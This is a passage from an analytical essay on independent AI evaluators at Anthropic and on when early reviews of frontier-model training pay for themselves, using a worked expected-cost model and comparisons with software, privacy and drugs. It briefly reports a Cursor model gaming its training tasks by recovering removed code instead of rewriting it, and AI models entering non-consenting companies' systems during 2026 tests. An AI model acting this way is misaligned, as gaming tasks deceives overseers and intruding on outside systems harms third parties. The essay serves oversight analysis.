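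In October, Anthropic began giving a METR team this kind of access. Anthropic's criteria for independence include holding no shares in the company under evaluation (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that the six evaluators can publish their conclusions without a company veto. Anthropic can still require some redactions, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). In the same article, Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's head of policy, argues that access also has to come with expertise and repeatable tests.

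Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared embedded evaluators to the government supervisors who work inside banks. Gyges (2026) rejects the comparison in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, arguing that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it has. METR acknowledges that some of its employees have close social ties to people at AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those companies' staff. Gyges thinks the rules for accountants would probably disqualify METR.

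The point about authority is hard to answer, because a bank cannot dismiss its supervisor. The social ties matter too, but evaluators with no connection to the industry may lack the skills to examine a frontier model. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026), who worked on METR's Hugging Face investigation, suggests a partial remedy. Evaluators would publish as much of their evidence and methods as they can, so that other scientists can form their own views and notice an evaluator who is too friendly. Redactions like Anthropic's in November limit how well this can work.

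A legal requirement for outside audits could make evaluators less dependent on a company's invitation. Charnock and colleagues cite Illinois's SB 315, which requires large frontier developers to hire a third party each year to audit their compliance with its rules. Six companies have also promised the White House that they will hire outside auditors by the end of December 2026. In both cases the company hires the auditor, so an auditor who wants to be rehired still has a reason to stay on good terms with it.

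## When does an early review pay for itself?

An early review pays for itself when fixing flaws late is expensive, or when the review catches flaws that later reviews would miss. Otherwise, it usually costs more than it saves. A small calculation with invented numbers shows how much each condition matters, and published estimates of training costs help show which numbers are realistic.

### The expected cost of a flaw

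Suppose a company's training data may contain a flaw, such as a source it had no right to use, and the company holds one review to look for it. The average cost of the review and the flaw together is:

expected cost = c + (1 − p) × f × a + p × [d × r + (1 − d) × H]

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| p | Chance that the flaw exists |
| c | Price of the review |
| f | Chance of a false alarm when there is no flaw |
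| a | Cost of each false alarm |
| d | Chance that the review catches the flaw, if it exists |
| r | Cost of fixing the flaw at that stage |
| H | Harm if the flaw escapes |

The company pays for the review whatever the result. If the data is sound, the company may also waste money on a false alarm. If the data is flawed, the company either pays for a repair or leaves the flaw in the data.

For an early review (1) followed by a late one (2), the formula becomes:

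expected cost = c₁ + c₂ + (1 − p) × (f₁ × a₁ + f₂ × a₂) + p × [d₁ × r₁ + (1 − d₁) × (d₂ × r₂ + (1 − d₂) × H)]

Here d₂ is the chance that the late review catches a flaw the early one has missed.

### A worked example

In this example, all costs are in millions of dollars. The data has a 20% chance of being flawed, and a flaw that goes uncaught costs 1,000. Each review costs 2. A review just before release catches 80% of flaws and raises no false alarms, but fixing a flaw at that stage means retraining the model, which costs 300. A review of the data before training catches only 40% of flaws, but fixing one then costs 5. When the data is sound, this earlier review raises a false alarm 10% of the time, and each false alarm costs 10.

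With no review, the expected cost is 200. With the release review alone, it is:

2 + 0.2 × (0.8 × 300 + 0.2 × 1,000) = 90.0

With the data review alone, it is:

2 + 0.8 × 0.1 × 10 + 0.2 × (0.4 × 5 + 0.6 × 1,000) = 123.2

The data review is therefore a poor replacement for the release review, because it misses more than half the flaws. It is a good addition, though. If the two reviews miss flaws independently, holding both costs:

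2 + 2 + 0.8 + 0.2 × [0.4 × 5 + 0.6 × (0.8 × 300 + 0.2 × 1,000)] = 58.0

Assuming that the two reviews are independent is generous, because reviewers who work from the same list of suspicious sources will tend to miss the same things. In the worst case, the data review catches only flaws that the release review would have caught anyway. Of every 100 flaws, the data review then catches 40, the release review catches another 40, and 20 escape, the same number as without the data review. The data review only makes some repairs cheaper, and the cost of holding both reviews rises to 69.2.

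Now suppose that a late fix also costs only 10, perhaps because the company can correct the fault without retraining:

| Assumptions | Release review alone | Both reviews | Saved by the data review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late fix costs 300, independent misses | 90.0 | 58.0 | 32.0 |
| Late fix costs 300, complete overlap | 90.0 | 69.2 | 20.8 |
| Late fix costs 10, independent misses | 43.6 | 30.2 | 13.4 |
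| Late fix costs 10, complete overlap | 43.6 | 46.0 | −2.4 |

The early review loses money only if it finds nothing that the late review would miss and a late fix costs less than 40, the break-even point. If the two reviews miss flaws independently of each other, the early review pays for itself even when late fixes are cheap, because it stops some flaws that would otherwise have reached the public.

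A late fix can look cheaper than it is if the harm it leaves behind isn't counted. If a filter costs 10 but leaves 30% of the harm, which costs another 300, the total is 310, slightly more than retraining.

The early review may also cost much more than 2. Reading a list of data sources is cheap, but if generating a model's outputs during reinforcement learning costs $100 million, OpenAI's 20% monitoring overhead adds $20 million. In the example with independent misses, the early review pays for itself as long as it costs less than 34.

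### When the company doesn't bear the harm

The formula counts the harm to everyone, but a company might pay for only part of it. Suppose an escaped flaw costs the company 100 in fines and lost customers, and the public bears the other 900. Retraining costs 300, so if the release review finds the flaw, the company saves money by releasing the model anyway. The review then prevents no harm unless a law or a gate forces the company to act.

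The same company would spend 5 to fix the flaw before training. Its own expected cost is 20 with no review and 15.2 with the data review. An early review can therefore lead a company to fix a flaw that it would knowingly release if it found the flaw a few months later.

This assumes that managers respond to costs, but AstraZeneca's old incentives for its drug teams discouraged that. If managers ignore half of what a review finds, the review effectively catches half as many flaws.

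### What would retraining cost?

Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, give a formula for converting computing operations into money:

cost = operations ÷ (chip's peak speed × share of peak speed achieved × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

The speed is in operations per second, so multiplying by 3,600 gives operations per hour. Their usual chip has a peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second. They assume it achieves 15% to 35% of this in pre-training and costs $1.50 to $3 an hour.

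*backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a forum post, relays company figures showing that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 used at most 10^26 operations, including later training. At 25% of peak speed and $2 an hour, a run of that size takes about 112 million chip-hours and costs about $225 million. Using the ends of the ranges for speed and price, the cost is between about $120 million and $560 million. Many of the models used considerably less computing power, but a reply to the post suggests that the most capable ones may have used more. Anthropic's chips and prices may also differ from those in the formula.

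The invented figure of $300 million is plausible for a large model. According to Poleg's *The price of the frontier*, the most expensive training run as of July 2026 had cost hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times as much as GPT-4. These estimates come from Epoch AI and spread the cost of the chips over their working life. In 2024 Epoch AI forecast that the largest runs would cost more than a billion dollars by 2027 if costs kept rising at the same rate.

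A company that has to retrain a model does not have to repeat all the work of developing it. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, with about 10% going to the final training runs of the models it released. The rest went to experiments, artificial training data and other research. For two smaller Chinese companies, Z.ai and MiniMax, they estimate that final runs took 12% and 23%, with wide margins of error. If a reviewer finds a bad data source late, the company can usually keep what it learned from its experiments and pay only for another final run. It would lose more if it had chosen its training methods because they worked well on the bad data.

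Retraining is also a small expense for the largest developers. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. Repeating a $225 million training run would cost a little over 2% of that.

The delay from a late fix may cost more than the computing. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes how the Allen Institute for AI trained a fairly small open model in about 56 days, for roughly $2.75 million at market prices. Pre-training and its final stages took 47 of those days. A commercial developer that lost a similar amount of time would also lose sales, and perhaps customers, to its rivals, and those losses are part of the cost of a late fix. If they added 400 to the 300 in the example, the early review would save 57.6 instead of 32.0.

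### How much of the training has to be repeated?

The cost of a late fix depends on whether the company has to repeat pre-training or only the later training.

Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026) report in *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* that pre-training the larger version of Olmo 3 took about 1.05 million chip-hours. The preference training and reinforcement learning that produced its reasoning model took about 97,000, roughly a tenth as many. At $2 per chip-hour, pre-training would cost about $2.1 million and the later training about $0.2 million. These figures cover only the final runs. Experiments and failed runs made up more than 90% of the computing used for each later stage, so a team that had to find a new reward design, rather than fix a mistake in the old one, could spend far more than $0.2 million.

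Frontier developers probably spend a larger share on later training. Kourabi and Patel (2026) write that leading laboratories are concentrating on expanding reinforcement learning. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) estimates how best to divide a fixed computing budget between pretraining and reinforcement learning. The best share for reinforcement learning rose from about 20% for a model with 50 million parameters to about 28% for one with 680 million. Those models are far smaller than frontier models, so the figures are at most weak evidence about frontier training.

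Cursor, which makes programming tools, used more computing power to post-train its Composer 1.5 model than went into pre-training the base model, according to the marketing firm Digital Applied. Post-training's share of the cost may be even higher than its share of computing power if, as Denain and Wu assume, chips do less useful work per hour in reinforcement learning than in pre-training.

As later training grows, faults in it become more expensive to fix after the run. This strengthens the case for reviewing the tasks and rewards before reinforcement learning starts, and for monitoring the run. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes a model built on the same base checkpoint as its predecessor but trained on 25 times as many artificial tasks. In some of these tasks, the model was supposed to rewrite code that had been removed, but it recovered information about the missing code instead.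 Cursor found these shortcuts with its monitoring tools. Correcting them may have been expensive, but it did not require a new base model.

### Which field does a frontier model resemble?

Software, privacy and drug development differ in the quantities that decide whether early review pays. A frontier model resembles each of them in some respects:

| | Software | Personal data | Drugs | Frontier model |
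|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of redoing work | Usually low | Low before training, sometimes a whole model afterwards | High | High for pre-training, often lower for later training |
| Do early tests predict later harm? | Well for many coding errors | Well for rights in the data, poorly for leaks | Moderately | Well for rights in the data, poorly for many abilities |
| Can the company recall a release? | It can issue a fix, which customers must install | It cannot retrieve leaked data | It can stop sales | Yes on its own servers, no once it publishes the weights |
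| Can harm occur during development? | Rarely | Yes, from collection onwards | Yes, to trial volunteers | Yes, including to outsiders |

A data flaw in a frontier model is most like a privacy flaw in how much work must be redone. Regulators have ordered companies to delete whole models over privacy violations, though only fairly narrow models. A fault in later training is closer to the software bugs that Menzies and colleagues studied, because engineers can return to a saved version. But retraining can change behaviour unrelated to the fault, so testers have to examine the whole model again.

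Using the drug industry's cost of failure to estimate the savings from early review of an AI model would exaggerate those savings. Chemists usually cannot repair a molecule that turns out to be toxic in a large trial, so the company loses most of what it spent on that drug. An AI company, by contrast, can often retrain or restrict a flawed model and still sell it.

Early tests for dangerous abilities are more like tests on animals, because both examine a substitute for what will reach the public. Drug researchers have compared results in animals and people for hundreds of drugs. AI developers have no public record of that size showing how often tests on a small model or a checkpoint predicted harm from the finished model. Such a record could also go out of date quickly, because developers change their training methods with every model, while the biology of test animals stays much the same.

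A weak test can still be worth running if false alarms cost little. In the worked example with independent misses, the data review would be worth running even if it caught only one flaw in 30. But if each false alarm cost 410 instead of 10, because the company cancelled a sound training run, the review would save nothing even if it caught the original 40% of flaws. A doubtful early result is therefore a good reason to isolate a model or monitor it more closely, but a much weaker reason to abandon it.

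A model kept on the company's own servers is easier to recall than most software, because customers don't have to install anything. If being able to withdraw the model cut the cost of an escaped flaw from 1,000 to 400, the data review would save 22.4 instead of 32.0. Published weights are harder to recall than a drug. Pharmacies can return their stock and patients eventually run out of pills, but people can copy a file indefinitely. Both comparisons leave out what a model may have done before it was withdrawn, such as writing training data for its successor.

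Ordinary software is the least useful guide to harm during development. Privacy is a closer comparison, because a company can break the law by collecting data long before it has a product. Drug trials also expose people to risk before approval, but researchers limit the dose and the number of volunteers. During tests in 2026, by contrast, AI models entered the systems of companies that had not agreed to take part.

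Such harm can make an early review worthwhile when it otherwise would not be. In the one case where the data review did not pay for itself, late repair was cheap and the two reviews overlapped completely. If an undetected flaw in that case also does 100 units of harm before the release review, the total cost is 63.6 with the release review alone and 58.0 with both reviews. The data review then pays for itself because it finds some flaws before they do that harm, even though it finds nothing that the release review would have missed.
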